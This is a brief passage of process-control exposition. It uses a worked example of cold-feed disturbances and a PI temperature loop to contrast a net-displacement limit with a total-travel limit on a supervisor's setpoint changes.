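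Limits on a setpoint's net displacement and on its total travel restrict different things. Suppose the vessel's supervisor doubles the feedback with the rule r = 120 − y. Each inflow of cold feed from the earlier examples raises the setpoint by 0.8 degrees and then lets it return, so the net displacement is zero and the travel is 1.6 degrees. A net limit of 3 degrees would never restrict these corrections. A travel limit of 10 degrees per day would let the supervisor respond in full to six such inflows, after which the PI controller would handle the rest alone. The travel limit restricts how often the supervisor can change the loop's response to disturbances, but the supervisor can reach that limit while its corrections are still useful.
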